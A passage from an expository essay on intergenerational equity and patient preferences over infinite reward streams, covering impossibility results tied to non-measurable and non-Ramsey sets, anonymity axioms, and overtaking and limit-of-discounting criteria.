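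When rewards can be any number in [0, 1], Zame needs only weak Pareto. The same reasoning shows that if the ordering were measurable, almost all streams would be exactly as good as some fixed stream z. If we add a small amount to the reward in every period, and these amounts shrink fast enough from one period to the next, more than half of all streams (by probability) have room for the increase without exceeding 1. Raising a set of streams doesn't change its probability, so the original and raised sets each contain more than half of all streams and must overlap. But almost all the original streams would be as good as z, and by weak Pareto their raised versions would be better than z, so some streams in the overlap would have to be both, which is impossible. This confirms the conjecture for the case Fleurbaey and Michel had in mind. Zame notes that it also applies to a single, perfectly patient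 player in a repeated game who prefers higher payoffs.

Zame proved that if a formula of set theory defines a complete ordering, the standard axioms, including choice, cannot prove that the ordering satisfies both finite anonymity and weak Pareto. A formula could still define an ordering that does. Kurt Gödel described a universe of sets in which a formula arranges all streams in a definite order, and that order gives a rule for working through Szpilrajn's unranked pairs. But the standard axioms leave open whether Gödel's universe contains every set, so they cannot establish that the rule works.

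### Other irregular sets

Lauwers circulated a different proof at about the same time as Zame. It builds on a theorem by Frank Ramsey, who also condemned discounting. Ramsey proved that however we divide the pairs of whole numbers into two classes, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all belong to one class. This can fail if we divide infinite sets of numbers instead of pairs. A class of infinite sets is called a *non-Ramsey set* if every infinite set of numbers has some infinite subsets that belong to the class and some that don't. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that Solovay's model contains no non-Ramsey sets.

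Lauwers uses the agent's preferences to define one. Take an infinite set of dates, such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. Let stream a have 1s from date 2 until just before date 4, from date 6 until just before date 8, and so on, and let stream b have its 1s in the gaps:

a = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...)

b = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ...)

The set of dates belongs to the class if the agent prefers b to a. Suppose the agent does. If date 2 is removed and two streams are built from the remaining dates in the same way, b takes the role of a, and a without its first two 1s takes the role of b. The agent still prefers the old b, which is now in the role of a, so the smaller set is outside the class. If the agent instead preferred a or was indifferent, Lauwers removes other dates until the stream in the role of b has gained enough 1s for the agent to prefer it, which puts the smaller set in the class.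 Every infinite set of dates therefore has infinite subsets both inside and outside the class.

This argument needs only infinite Pareto, not strong Pareto. In 2011, Ram Sewak Dubey extended the result to weak Pareto for sets of reward levels that contain an ordered copy of the integers.

Dubey and Laguzzi added a topological version in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020, published in a journal in 2023). A set is *nowhere dense* if every region contains a smaller region that the set misses. A set is *meagre*, and in this sense negligible, if a list of nowhere dense sets covers it. A set has the *Baire property* if it differs from some open set only by a meagre set. If a patient ordering exists, then some sets lack this property.

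| Source | Reward levels | Pareto axiom | A complete ordering with finite anonymity implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zame | [0, 1] | Weak | A non-measurable set |
| Zame | 0 and 1 | Strong | A non-measurable set |
| Lauwers | 0 and 1 | Infinite | A non-Ramsey set |
| Dubey | Any set with an ordered copy of the integers | Weak | A non-Ramsey set |
| Dubey and Laguzzi | 0 and 1 | Infinite | A set without the Baire property |

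The topological version rests on weaker assumptions than Zame's. Solovay's model assumes an *inaccessible cardinal*, an infinity so large that the standard axioms cannot prove it exists. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) point out in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* that Saharon Shelah showed this assumption is not needed for the Baire property. Doubts about whether very large infinities make sense therefore give no reason to expect an explicit patient ordering.

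Dubey and Laguzzi also show that the converse implications fail, by describing a model of set theory that contains all three kinds of irregular set but no complete ordering of 0–1 streams with finite anonymity and infinite Pareto. Such an ordering therefore requires strictly more of the axiom of choice than the irregular sets do. Lauwers shows that a free ultrafilter, a non-constructive way of deciding which infinite sets of periods count as large, is enough to produce such an ordering.

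### How many pairs does a patient agent rank strictly?

The proof that p = 0 in the coin-flip argument doesn't rely on completeness or Pareto, so it applies to any measurable ranking that treats periods equally, including incomplete ones such as the overtaking criterion. Such a ranking almost always leaves two random streams tied or unranked. Dubey and Laguzzi proved a topological counterpart for rankings that satisfy finite anonymity and strong Pareto. If the sets of strictly ranked pairs have the Baire property, they are meagre, so nearly all pairs are tied or unranked in the topological sense too.

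Zame claimed that the same is true of every ranking with finite anonymity, measurable or not. A complete patient ordering would then treat almost all pairs as ties, so its completeness would mean little. Greinecker and Nielsen disproved this claim by slightly changing Svensson's construction. They group all streams that are finite rearrangements of one another and use Suppes–Sen to rank the groups. They then complete the ranking without allowing ties between groups, whereas Svensson's method can create new ties. In the resulting ordering, two streams are equally good only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. This has probability zero for two random streams, so the agent strictly prefers one stream to the other in almost every pair.

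Zame's mistake was to infer that the union of two sets has inner measure zero because each set does. The *inner measure* of a set is the largest probability of any measurable set inside it. Zame correctly showed that the set of pairs in which x is better has inner measure zero, as does the set in which y is better. But their union may not, because two non-measurable sets with inner measure zero can together fill almost the whole space. The inference is valid when both sets are measurable, and Zame's later proofs use it only in that case, so his other theorems stand.

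Greinecker and Nielsen show how irregular their own ordering is in a correction written for the journal that published Zame's paper, under the same title, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* The set of pairs (x, y) in which x is better than y has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. The agent has a definite preference between almost any two random streams, but the probability that it prefers the first is undefined.

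### Explicit rules and numerical scores

Dubey's condition on the reward levels also determines whether a welfare function can satisfy finite anonymity and weak Pareto. In their October 2026 paper on almost weak Pareto, Dubey and Laguzzi prove that every complete ordering satisfying that axiom and finite anonymity is non-constructive if and only if no welfare function satisfies both. Here, non-constructive means that the ordering's existence implies that a non-Ramsey set exists.

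If the levels contain an ordered copy of the integers, there is no welfare function. Orderings still exist by Svensson's theorem, since strong Pareto implies almost weak Pareto, but Dubey's result shows that they are all non-constructive. If the levels contain no such copy, the paper's counting rule is an explicit welfare function, and the ordering it represents is explicit too. So under these axioms, whenever an agent can't have a numerical score for streams, it can't have an explicit ordering of them either.

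Other axioms do not link the two questions in this way. The lexicographic order on pairs of numbers is explicit but has no numerical score, and some welfare functions exist that nobody can write down. One such function, built from reference streams, satisfies finite anonymity and weak dominance. Alcantud notes that picking the reference streams requires the axiom of choice, and calls the function useless partly for that reason.

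### Can an ordering that nobody can describe matter?

Lauwers argues in the 2014 survey that how to evaluate policies for the distant future is a normative question, and that non-constructive mathematics should not be used to answer it. On this view, only well-defined criteria belong in the discussion, so Svensson's proof "contributes almost nothing" to settling how to rank streams. In the 2009 paper, Lauwers borrows the mathematician Hermann Weyl's comparison of a non-constructive proof to an announcement that a treasure exists, without its location, and adds that in this case nobody will ever disclose the location.

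This is hard to dispute as a point about guidance. An agent choosing between (2, 2, 5, 5, ...) and (1, 4, 5, 5, ...) learns nothing from the existence of an ordering that favours the first, because another ordering that meets the same conditions favours the second. The agent could settle this pair with a further principle, such as comparing totals, but the theorems show that no explicit set of principles will settle every pair. By contrast, a discounting agent with bounded rewards can estimate a stream's value as accurately as it likes from enough of the early rewards.

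Svensson's theorem is more useful against the charge that undiscounted preferences are incoherent, because it shows that some ordering satisfies completeness, finite anonymity and strong Pareto together. Even someone who rejects the axiom of choice has to accept that the three are consistent, provided that the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms are. Choice implies that a patient ordering exists, and adding choice to the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms creates no new contradiction, so no one can disprove the existence of such an ordering from those axioms alone if they are consistent.

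An agent also doesn't need the whole ordering at once. It chooses among finitely many options at a time, so it can settle unranked pairs as they come up, using the basic step of Szpilrajn's proof. It checks whether its existing verdicts imply an answer, decides freely if they don't, and sticks to the new verdict from then on. An idealised agent that can inspect entire streams will never contradict itself, violate either axiom, or use the axiom of choice when it proceeds this way.

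The drawback is that the agent's verdicts depend on its history. Its hundredth decision may depend on how it happened to settle the first ninety-nine, and another agent with the same principles could rank the same two streams the opposite way. Lauwers would leave such pairs unranked, and interprets incompleteness as the result of being unbiased. This seems right for a planner, because the generations who lose from a decision can ask for a reason, and the planner has none to give. A single agent choosing among its own future rewards owes nobody else an explanation, so its arbitrary verdicts are easier to defend.

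## How strong can the demand for equal treatment be?

The impossibility theorems assume only finite anonymity, the weakest axiom of equal treatment. An agent can satisfy it and still prefer (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) to (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because turning one stream into the other moves infinitely many rewards. Lauwers regards that preference as a form of impatience. If that is right, equal treatment requires a stronger axiom.

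Under *fixed-step anonymity*, which Lauwers introduced in 1997, if we divide all periods into blocks of equal length and rearrange the rewards within each block, the new stream is as good as the original. With blocks of two periods, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) can become (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so the two are equally good. The blocks can have any length, so the axiom also covers every finite rearrangement. For example, blocks of 50 periods cover any reordering of the first 50 rewards.

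Under *strong anonymity*, rearranging a stream's rewards in any way leaves it equally good. Suppose one stream repeats ninety-nine 1s and one 0 forever, and another repeats one 1 and ninety-nine 0s. Both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can rearrange one into the other by matching 1s with 1s and 0s with 0s. Strong anonymity therefore ranks the two streams as equally good, even though 1s make up 99 per cent of the first and 1 per cent of the second. Fixed-step anonymity does not, because it only allows rearranging rewards within blocks of a fixed length, which leaves the long-run share of 1s unchanged.

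Stronger anonymity also lets an agent rank more pairs of streams. In *Ordering infinite utility streams: maximal anonymity*, Lauwers (2009) calculates the probability that two random streams of n rewards between 0 and 1 can be ranked. It is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ with Pareto alone and 2/(n + 1) with Pareto and anonymity. For ten periods, adding anonymity raises the probability from 1 in 512 to 2 in 11. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, the two axioms rank every pair of finite streams by counting the 1s. A strong enough anonymity axiom might do the same for infinite streams.

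### Infinite cycles

Strong anonymity conflicts with strong Pareto. The stream with 99 per cent ones is at least as high as the other in every period and higher in 98 of every 100, so strong Pareto ranks it above the other, but strong anonymity ranks them equally. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, credit Van Liedekerke and Lauwers (1997), in *Sacrificing the Patrol*, with identifying this conflict. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004), in *The Possibility of Ordering Infinite Utility Streams*, trace it to Diamond.

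Strong anonymity also rules out much weaker Pareto axioms. Let one stream be 0 in periods 2, 20, 200 and so on, and 1 in every other period. Let another be 1 in periods 1, 10, 100 and so on, and 0 in every other period. The first is never lower than the second, and the share of periods in which it is higher tends to 1. But each stream has infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so strong anonymity requires indifference between them.

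To find out which rearrangements cause the trouble, we can follow the rewards from period to period. Suppose the reward of period 2 moves to period 1, that of period 4 to period 2, that of period 6 to period 4, and so on. Meanwhile the reward of period 1 moves to period 3, that of period 3 to period 5, and so on. These moves form a single infinite cycle:

... → 8 → 6 → 4 → 2 → 1 → 3 → 5 → 7 → ...

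The stream with a 1 in every even period and a 0 in every odd one is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The rearrangement turns it into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is higher in the first period and the same in all others. An agent that satisfies strong Pareto must prefer the new stream, so it cannot be indifferent to this rearrangement.

The same construction works for any infinite cycle. We cut the cycle at some point, put 1s on the side from which the rewards arrive and 0s on the other side, and move every reward one step along. One period then gains a 1, and no period loses one. A finite cycle can't produce such a gain, because moving rewards around it leaves their total unchanged. Strong Pareto therefore rules out indifference to exactly those rearrangements that contain an infinite cycle.

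However, an agent can't always be indifferent to both of two rearrangements, even if all their cycles are finite. Swapping periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) into (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Then leaving period 1 alone and swapping periods 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on gives (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Each step only swaps neighbouring periods, but together they produce the infinite cycle above. By transitivity, an agent that is indifferent to both steps must be indifferent to their combined effect, which violates strong Pareto.

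Mitra and Basu (2007), in *On the Existence of Paretian Social Welfare Quasi-Orderings for Infinite Utility Streams*, give the exact condition. If an agent's ranking is transitive and strongly Paretian, all the rearrangements to which the agent is indifferent have only finite cycles, and they form a *group*, meaning that reversing one of them or carrying out two in succession always gives another member. Conversely, for any group of rearrangements with only finite cycles, there is a strongly Paretian ranking, possibly incomplete, under which the agent is indifferent to exactly those rearrangements. One such ranking is defined like Suppes–Sen, with the group's members replacing the finite rearrangements.

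Fixed-step rearrangements meet this condition. Their cycles stay within blocks of a fixed length, and if one rearrangement uses blocks of 4 and another uses blocks of 6, blocks of 12 contain both. The resulting ranking is still incomplete. In Lauwers's example, one stream has 1s only in periods 1, 6, 15, 28 and so on, and another has 1s only in periods 3, 10, 21, 36 and so on. The gaps between the 1s keep growing, so no rearrangement within blocks of a fixed length can turn one stream into the other.

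*Intergenerational equity and stationarity* (Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger, 2010) describes a larger group that also allows blocks ending at periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whose lengths grow without limit. But no group that is as large as possible can be described explicitly. Lauwers proved in the 2009 paper that if an anonymity axiom of this kind is compatible with strong Pareto and ranks all 0–1 streams, it requires a kind of ultrafilter and is therefore non-constructive. If such an axiom uses only rearrangements within successive blocks, it must also include exactly one of the two sets of neighbour swaps above, and equal treatment gives no reason to choose one over the other.

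### Does weak Pareto help?

An agent might hope to keep strong anonymity by requiring an improvement only when every period gains. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel showed that this fails too. In their example, the rewards rise along the whole infinite cycle. Written with the odd periods running backwards on the left, it looks like this:

| Period | ... | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
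| Original reward | ... | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/2 | 7/4 | 11/6 | ... |
| After moving each reward one place left | ... | 1/3 | 1 | 3/2 | 7/4 | 11/6 | 15/8 | ... |

The rewards increase from left to right, approaching 0 on the left and 2 on the right without reaching either. Moving them all one place left therefore raises the reward in every period, although the second row contains the same rewards as the first. Unlike the example with 99 per cent ones, this move does not change how often any reward occurs, since each occurs once in both rows.

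These reward levels are ordered like the integers, and the same conflict arises with any other set of levels ordered this way. If the permitted levels contain no such set, there is no conflict, because the counting function of Dubey and Laguzzi satisfies both strong anonymity and almost weak Pareto. Lauwers found that when the levels include all the fractions between 0 and 2, replacing strong Pareto with weak Pareto does not allow indifference to any more rearrangements.

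### Stationarity and the start of the calendar

Fixed-step anonymity is compatible with strong Pareto, but not if the agent is also stationary. The earlier proof with alternating streams already shows that a stationary, strongly Paretian agent prefers one of two streams that fixed-step anonymity ranks equally. An agent that accepts fixed-step anonymity is indifferent to swapping periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. By stationarity, it must also be indifferent when these swaps all move one period later, to periods 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. No strongly Paretian agent can be indifferent to both sets of swaps, because doing one after the other moves rewards along an infinite cycle.

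Demichelis and colleagues examined how much anonymity a stationary agent can have. They found that the group of rearrangements that leave the agent indifferent must remain the same when its members are moved one period later or, with an adjustment for the first period, one period earlier. This still allows more than finite anonymity. For example, an agent can be indifferent to swapping periods 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 9 and 10, 16 and 17, and so on, all at once. Moving these swaps one period later gives 2 and 3, 5 and 6, 10 and 11, and so on. Combining the two sets creates only short cycles because the swaps are far enough apart.

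Demichelis and colleagues give an explicit example of a stationary, strongly Paretian ranking that is indifferent to rearrangements within blocks, provided that the blocks longer than one period become rare enough. Each of these rearrangements leaves infinitely many periods in place. They suspect, but did not prove, that the same is true of every rearrangement to which a stationary, strongly Paretian agent can be indifferent. They also report an unpublished result by Mitra that the overtaking criterion, which is stationary, satisfies no anonymity axiom stronger than the finite one.

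Without stationarity, fixed-step anonymity depends on where the calendar starts. The agent is indifferent between (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). By strong Pareto, it prefers (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) to the second stream, and therefore also to the first. But (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is the first stream with every 1 after the first moved one period earlier. If preferring (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) to (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is a form of impatience, the axiom meant to prevent it leads to the same kind of preference from the second period on.

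### How much sensitivity survives strong anonymity?

Another option is to accept strong anonymity and give up most of Pareto. In *Maximal sensitivity under Strong Anonymity*, Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022) ask how sensitive preferences can then be to a single reward. Besides strong anonymity, they also assume monotonicity, continuity in the sup metric and a very mild aversion to inequality. This last axiom requires only that at some exchange rate, however low, a loss to a better-off period is acceptable in return for a gain to a worse-off one.

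The answer depends on the stream's long-run floor, or limit inferior. Raising one reward can improve the stream only if that reward was below the floor. To see why, suppose the first reward is 0.3 and the rest alternate between 0 and 1, so that the floor is 0:

(0.3, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

Since there are infinitely many 0s and 1s, we can rearrange this stream into (1, 0.3, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The result is at least as high in every period as (0.6, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Raising the 0.3 to 0.6 therefore can't make the original stream better, and by monotonicity it can't make the stream worse.

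The aversion to inequality extends this result to rewards above 1. Suppose the first reward is 5, and the agent accepts lowering it by 0.1 in return for raising a 0 to 1 elsewhere in the stream. Raising one 0 to 1 makes no difference by itself, because infinitely many 0s and 1s remain. Lowering the first reward by 0.1 therefore can't make the stream worse by itself. After 40 such steps, the first reward is 1 and the stream is no worse than it was at the start.

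Continuity extends the result to streams that settle at a single level. An agent that accepts all these axioms is indifferent between a stream of 1s and a stream with 100 in each of the first million periods and 1 forever after. It can still prefer (1, 1, 1, ...) to (0, 1, 1, ...), since the 0 is below the floor and no rearrangement removes it. The threshold-counting function from October 2026 is also sensitive to rewards below the floor, but it is not continuous.

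Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim's *rank-discounted utilitarianism* is one rule that is as sensitive as these axioms allow. It replaces every reward above the floor with the floor, sorts the rewards from lowest to highest, and discounts them by rank. With a discount factor of 0.9, it sorts (5, 1, 2, 5, 5, ...) into (1, 2, 5, 5, ...) and scores it 0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.33. The dates of the rewards don't affect the score, and the lowest rewards get the most weight.

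*Strongly anonymous utilitarianism* removes the discounting by rank. *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* (Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber 2022) defines it by sorting two streams in the same way and adding the differences between them. If infinitely many differences remain, their total must not depend on the order in which we add them. If utility equals reward, (2, 2, 5, 5, ...) is better than (0, 3, 5, 5, ...) by 1, and changing one of the 5s to 100 in either stream has no effect. The rule resembles Ramsey's shortfall from Bliss, except that the benchmark is the stream's own long-run floor. The published version, *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity* (2025), applies the rule to Ramsey's model of saving, where it leads to an efficient and sustainable stream.

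With one further axiom, the 2020 paper derives the population-ethics result that adding people to an infinite population never makes it better. Adding someone below the floor makes it worse or leaves it unchanged, and adding someone at or above the floor makes no difference. The counterpart for a single agent would be that inserting an extra good period never improves an infinite life.

### Is order in time irrelevant?

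The case for strong anonymity is most persuasive when streams describe people. Climate policy, for example, affects how many children people have and which children are born. The seventh person in one stream and the seventh in another may then share only their position, so comparing the streams position by position has no particular meaning. Asheim and colleagues argue that if nobody can observe the identities of future people, two lists of the same well-being levels in different orders describe the same prospect, so an agent must be indifferent between them.

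Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, accepts that order does not matter for an unordered set of people but denies this for successive generations. In a finite population, anonymity gives equal weight to groups of equal size. With infinitely many generations, the natural measure of a group's size is its long-run share of the periods, which strong anonymity leaves out. A weekly event, for example, has a larger share than a yearly one, even if both happen infinitely often.

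Lauwers uses this point against rank-discounted utilitarianism. Suppose one stream has the rewards 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on in periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a million in all the remaining periods. A second stream has a million in periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on in all the remaining periods. The rule ranks the two streams equally. If the 3/4 in the second stream rises by 0.01, the rule ranks that stream higher, even though almost all of its rewards are below 1.

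*Permutation Invariance* falls between these positions. It requires only that applying the same rearrangement to both streams leaves their ranking unchanged. It suits cases in which the same people exist under both options but have no natural order. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) shows that the axiom is compatible with strong Pareto, but that no complete ranking satisfies both.

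A complete, transitive ranking cannot satisfy both Permutation Invariance and strong Pareto. Swapping periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns each of the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) into the other. If the agent preferred one of them, Permutation Invariance would reverse the preference, so a complete ranking must tie them. Swapping periods 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on does the same for (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so these must also tie. By transitivity, (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is then as good as (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which violates strong Pareto.

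In the example of 99 and 1 per cent, the stream with 99 per cent ones is better by strong Pareto alone, so the order of the periods plays no part. To see where order matters, suppose instead that one stream has 1s only in periods 100, 200, 300 and so on, and the other has them in all the remaining periods, so that neither stream is at least as high as the other throughout. Fixed-step anonymity and strong Pareto together make the second stream better, because we can move the 1s of the first to the start of their 100-period blocks, where the second also has 1s. The percentages matter only if the order of the periods does, because under Permutation Invariance some rearrangement exchanges the two streams and the agent cannot prefer either.

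How strong the axiom should be therefore depends on what the entries of a stream represent. *Infinite utility* (2021) makes a related point about Pareto: what it implies can depend on which bearers of value we compare. When the entries are one agent's rewards, period 7 is the same period whichever option the agent chooses, so the argument from unknown identities does not apply. Sidgwick's principle does not support strong anonymity here either. It implies that a reward's date does not affect its value, but not that an agent should ignore a loss in 98 of every 100 periods.

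Finite anonymity seems to me enough to rule out favouring particular dates. A finite rearrangement only redistributes a fixed total, whereas moving rewards along an infinite cycle can add a 1 without taking anything away, so an agent that isn't indifferent to such a move need not be biased. Rearrangements that move infinitely many rewards, but only in finite cycles, are a harder case. They too only redistribute rewards, and an impartial agent would like to be indifferent to all of them, but Strong Pareto makes that impossible even if the agent's ranking is incomplete.

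## What can a patient agent rank if it accepts an incomplete ordering?

An agent that accepts finite anonymity and strong Pareto, and wants an ordering it can write down, has to leave some pairs of streams unranked. How many it leaves unranked depends on which other axioms it accepts. The Suppes–Sen principle, which uses only those two axioms, cannot rank (1, 4, 5, 5, ...) against (2, 2, 5, 5, ...). Economists have mostly tried to rank more pairs by recovering as much of the undiscounted sum as they can.

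### Adding up to a date

In 2007 Basu and Mitra proposed a cautious rule of this kind. It ranks x at least as high as y if, for some date T, x has at least as large a total over the first T periods and is at least as high as y in every later period. This makes (1, 4, 5, 5, ...) better than (2, 2, 5, 5, ...), because its total over the first two periods is 5 rather than 4 and the later periods are identical. Lauwers explains the rule by treating the periods as generations. The first T generations rank the streams by their total well-being, and every later generation agrees based on its own well-being alone.

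The rule rests on finite anonymity, strong Pareto and one further axiom. If two streams are the same from some date on, adding any third stream to both must not change their ranking. The ranking then depends only on the differences between the two streams in each period, not on where each period's scale has its zero.

Together with finite anonymity, this axiom forces the agent to add rewards. In the same pair, subtracting 1 from both first rewards and 2 from both second rewards leaves (0, 2, 5, 5, ...) and (1, 0, 5, 5, ...). By finite anonymity, (1, 0, 5, 5, ...) is exactly as good as (0, 1, 5, 5, ...), which is worse than (0, 2, 5, 5, ...) by strong Pareto. So (1, 4, 5, 5, ...) must be better than (2, 2, 5, 5, ...). Longer comparisons reduce to a series of such steps. Lauwers reports a theorem that an ordering satisfies all three axioms if and only if it agrees with every comparison that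 Basu and Mitra's rule makes.

Someone who cares most about the worst periods will reject the third axiom. Lauwers compares a stream that pays 0.3 for 3,001 periods with one that pays 0.2 for 2,000 periods, and both pay 0.5 forever afterwards. The first falls short of a constant 0.5 by a total of 600.2 and the second by 600, so an agent that adds up rewards prefers the second. An agent that accepts Hammond Equity in place of the third axiom prefers the first, because its lowest reward is higher.

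### Running totals

Basu and Mitra's rule requires one stream to be at least as high as the other in every period after some point, and many pairs don't meet this condition. Lauwers discusses an example of theirs, (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, ...) against (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...), in which the higher stream alternates every period forever. The first stream's running total is nevertheless always larger, by 0.2 after an odd number of periods and by 0.1 after an even number.

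Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced comparisons of this kind in 1965. Under the *overtaking* criterion, x is better than y if its running total is strictly higher at every date from some point on. Under the *catching-up* criterion, x is at least as good as y if its running total is at least as high at every date from some point on. David Gale's version, from 1967, is more lenient. It ranks x at least as high as y if any amount by which x's running total falls behind shrinks to zero. (The names vary. Some authors call the second of these rules overtaking and keep "catching-up" for Gale's.)

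All three rules rank (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, ...) above (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...). They rank (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) differently. The first stream's running total is 1 higher after every odd period, and the totals are equal after every even period. Strict overtaking leaves this pair unranked because the first stream loses its lead every second period. Catching-up ranks the first stream higher because its total never falls behind, while the second stream's does. If the agent also accepts fixed-step anonymity, the two streams are tied.

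None of the three can rank (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) against (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...). Subtracting the second stream from the first gives 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on. The first stream's running total is therefore 1 higher after every odd period and 1 lower after every even one, so neither stream stays ahead.

Brock (1970), in *An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion*, gave the classic justification for ranking one infinite stream above another when its running total is larger at every late date. In Brock's words, quoted by Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, the key condition is that "decisions on infinite programs are consistent with decisions on finite programs" of sufficient length. Asheim and Tungodden (2004), in *Resolving distributional conflicts between generations*, used conditions of the same type to characterise several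 rules, some that add rewards and some that put the worst-off first.

Such a condition can be stated using a spliced stream, which has the first n rewards of x followed by the rewards of y from period n + 1 on. If the spliced stream is better than y for every n from some date on, then x must be better than y. Each spliced stream differs from y in only finitely many periods, so Basu and Mitra's axioms already rank the two by their totals over those periods. Adding the splicing condition to those axioms therefore gives overtaking.

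Catching-up needs a stronger condition, under which x is better than y if, from some date on, none of the spliced streams is worse than y and infinitely many are better, even if others only tie. Without the requirement that none be worse, (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) would each have to be better than the other, because each has the larger running total at infinitely many dates.

The condition, though it sounds like common sense, can turn a lead that shrinks to zero into a strict preference. Compare (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) with the same stream postponed by one period, (0, 1/2, 1/4, ...). Both add up to exactly 1. The first stream's running total is ahead by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and always stays ahead, so overtaking and catching-up both rank it strictly better. Gale's rule ranks the two as equally good. An agent that cares about totals has no reason to prefer either stream.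 This counts in favour of Gale's version, or of a milder splicing condition used by Jonsson and Voorneveld that requires only that x be *at least as good* as y.

### The limit of discounted sums

A discounted sum can rank any two bounded streams, and the objection to it is that the discount factor is below 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld ask what happens to the ranking as the factor rises towards 1. For each factor δ, they take the discounted sum of the differences between x and y. If this number approaches a limit, x is better when the limit is positive, y is better when it is negative, and the two are equally good when it is zero. (If there is no limit, x still ranks at least as high as y provided that the lowest value the sum keeps returning to is not negative.)

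For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), the discounted difference is

1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + ... = 1/(1 + δ).

The difference is about 0.526 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.503 at 0.99, and it tends to 1/2 as the factor approaches 1. The first stream is therefore better by half of one period's reward.

The limit satisfies finite anonymity, even though discounting with any δ below 1 is impatient. Moving a 5 ahead of a 1 in the first two periods raises the discounted sum by 4(1 − δ), which goes to zero as δ approaches 1. The effect of any other finite swap also goes to zero.

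Averaging the leads also gives these answers, without discounting. In this pair the lead is 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., with an average of 1/2. Georg Frobenius showed in 1880 that whenever the average of the running totals converges, the discounted sums converge to the same number. For (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) against (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...), the lead alternates between 1 and −1, so its average is 0. The discounted difference is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which also tends to 0. This criterion therefore ranks the two streams as equally good, while running totals alone leave them unranked.

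Jonsson and Voorneveld use a principle about delay to defend the tie as the right answer, not just a product of this procedure. Let s be the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and suppose that putting some reward c in front of s leaves the agent exactly as well off as before. By stationarity, putting another c in front of both streams leaves them equally good, so (c, c, s) is as good as (c, s) and therefore as good as s. The streams (c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) differ only in their first two rewards, which add up to 2c in the first and 1 in the second. So c must be 1/2, the average reward in s.

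Their *Compensation Principle* generalises this. Postponing a stream by one period is a loss of exactly its long-run average, whenever that average exists. Together with strong Pareto and the requirement that adding the same stream to both options never changes their ranking, the principle ranks every pair of streams whose differences either have a convergent sum or eventually repeat in a cycle.

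This suggests another explanation for the preference that Lauwers calls impatient. The stream (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) postponed by one period, with a 0 inserted in the gap. An agent that wants 1/2 as compensation for the delay and gets nothing can object to the extra 0 without favouring early dates. But someone who accepts fixed-step anonymity could reply that half of all periods have a reward of 1 in either stream. I don't see that the Compensation Principle refutes this reply, since it offers a rival description of the same pair.

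The limit criterion never reverses a strict ranking made by the running-total rules, but it sometimes turns one into a tie. Suppose a stream gives a reward of 1 in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 in all others. Compared with the same stream postponed by one period, its running total is 1 higher in those periods and equal in the rest. Gale's rule therefore ranks the original strictly higher. But the stream's long-run average reward is 0, so the Compensation Principle ranks the two equally.

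Some pairs still remain unranked. Jonsson and Voorneveld take an example from earlier work on discounting, a stream that gains 1 in periods 4, 12, 48 and so on (2 × n! for n ≥ 2) and loses 1 in periods 6, 24, 120 and so on ((n + 1)! for the same n). As the discount factor approaches 1, the stream's discounted sum keeps moving between 3/4 and 1, so the criterion cannot rank it against a single reward of 0.9 in the first period.

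### Rankings that ignore the order of the dates

Running totals depend on the order in which we count the periods. Asheim, d’Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, show how much with these two streams:

x = (3/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

y = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)

Here x always leads, by 3/2 or by 1/2. Now reorder the periods of both streams in the same way, by moving two even-numbered periods to the front and then alternating odd and even ones:

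x becomes (0, 0, 3/2, 0, 1, 0, ...)

y becomes (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)

Each period still offers the same choice of rewards as before, but y now leads at every date.

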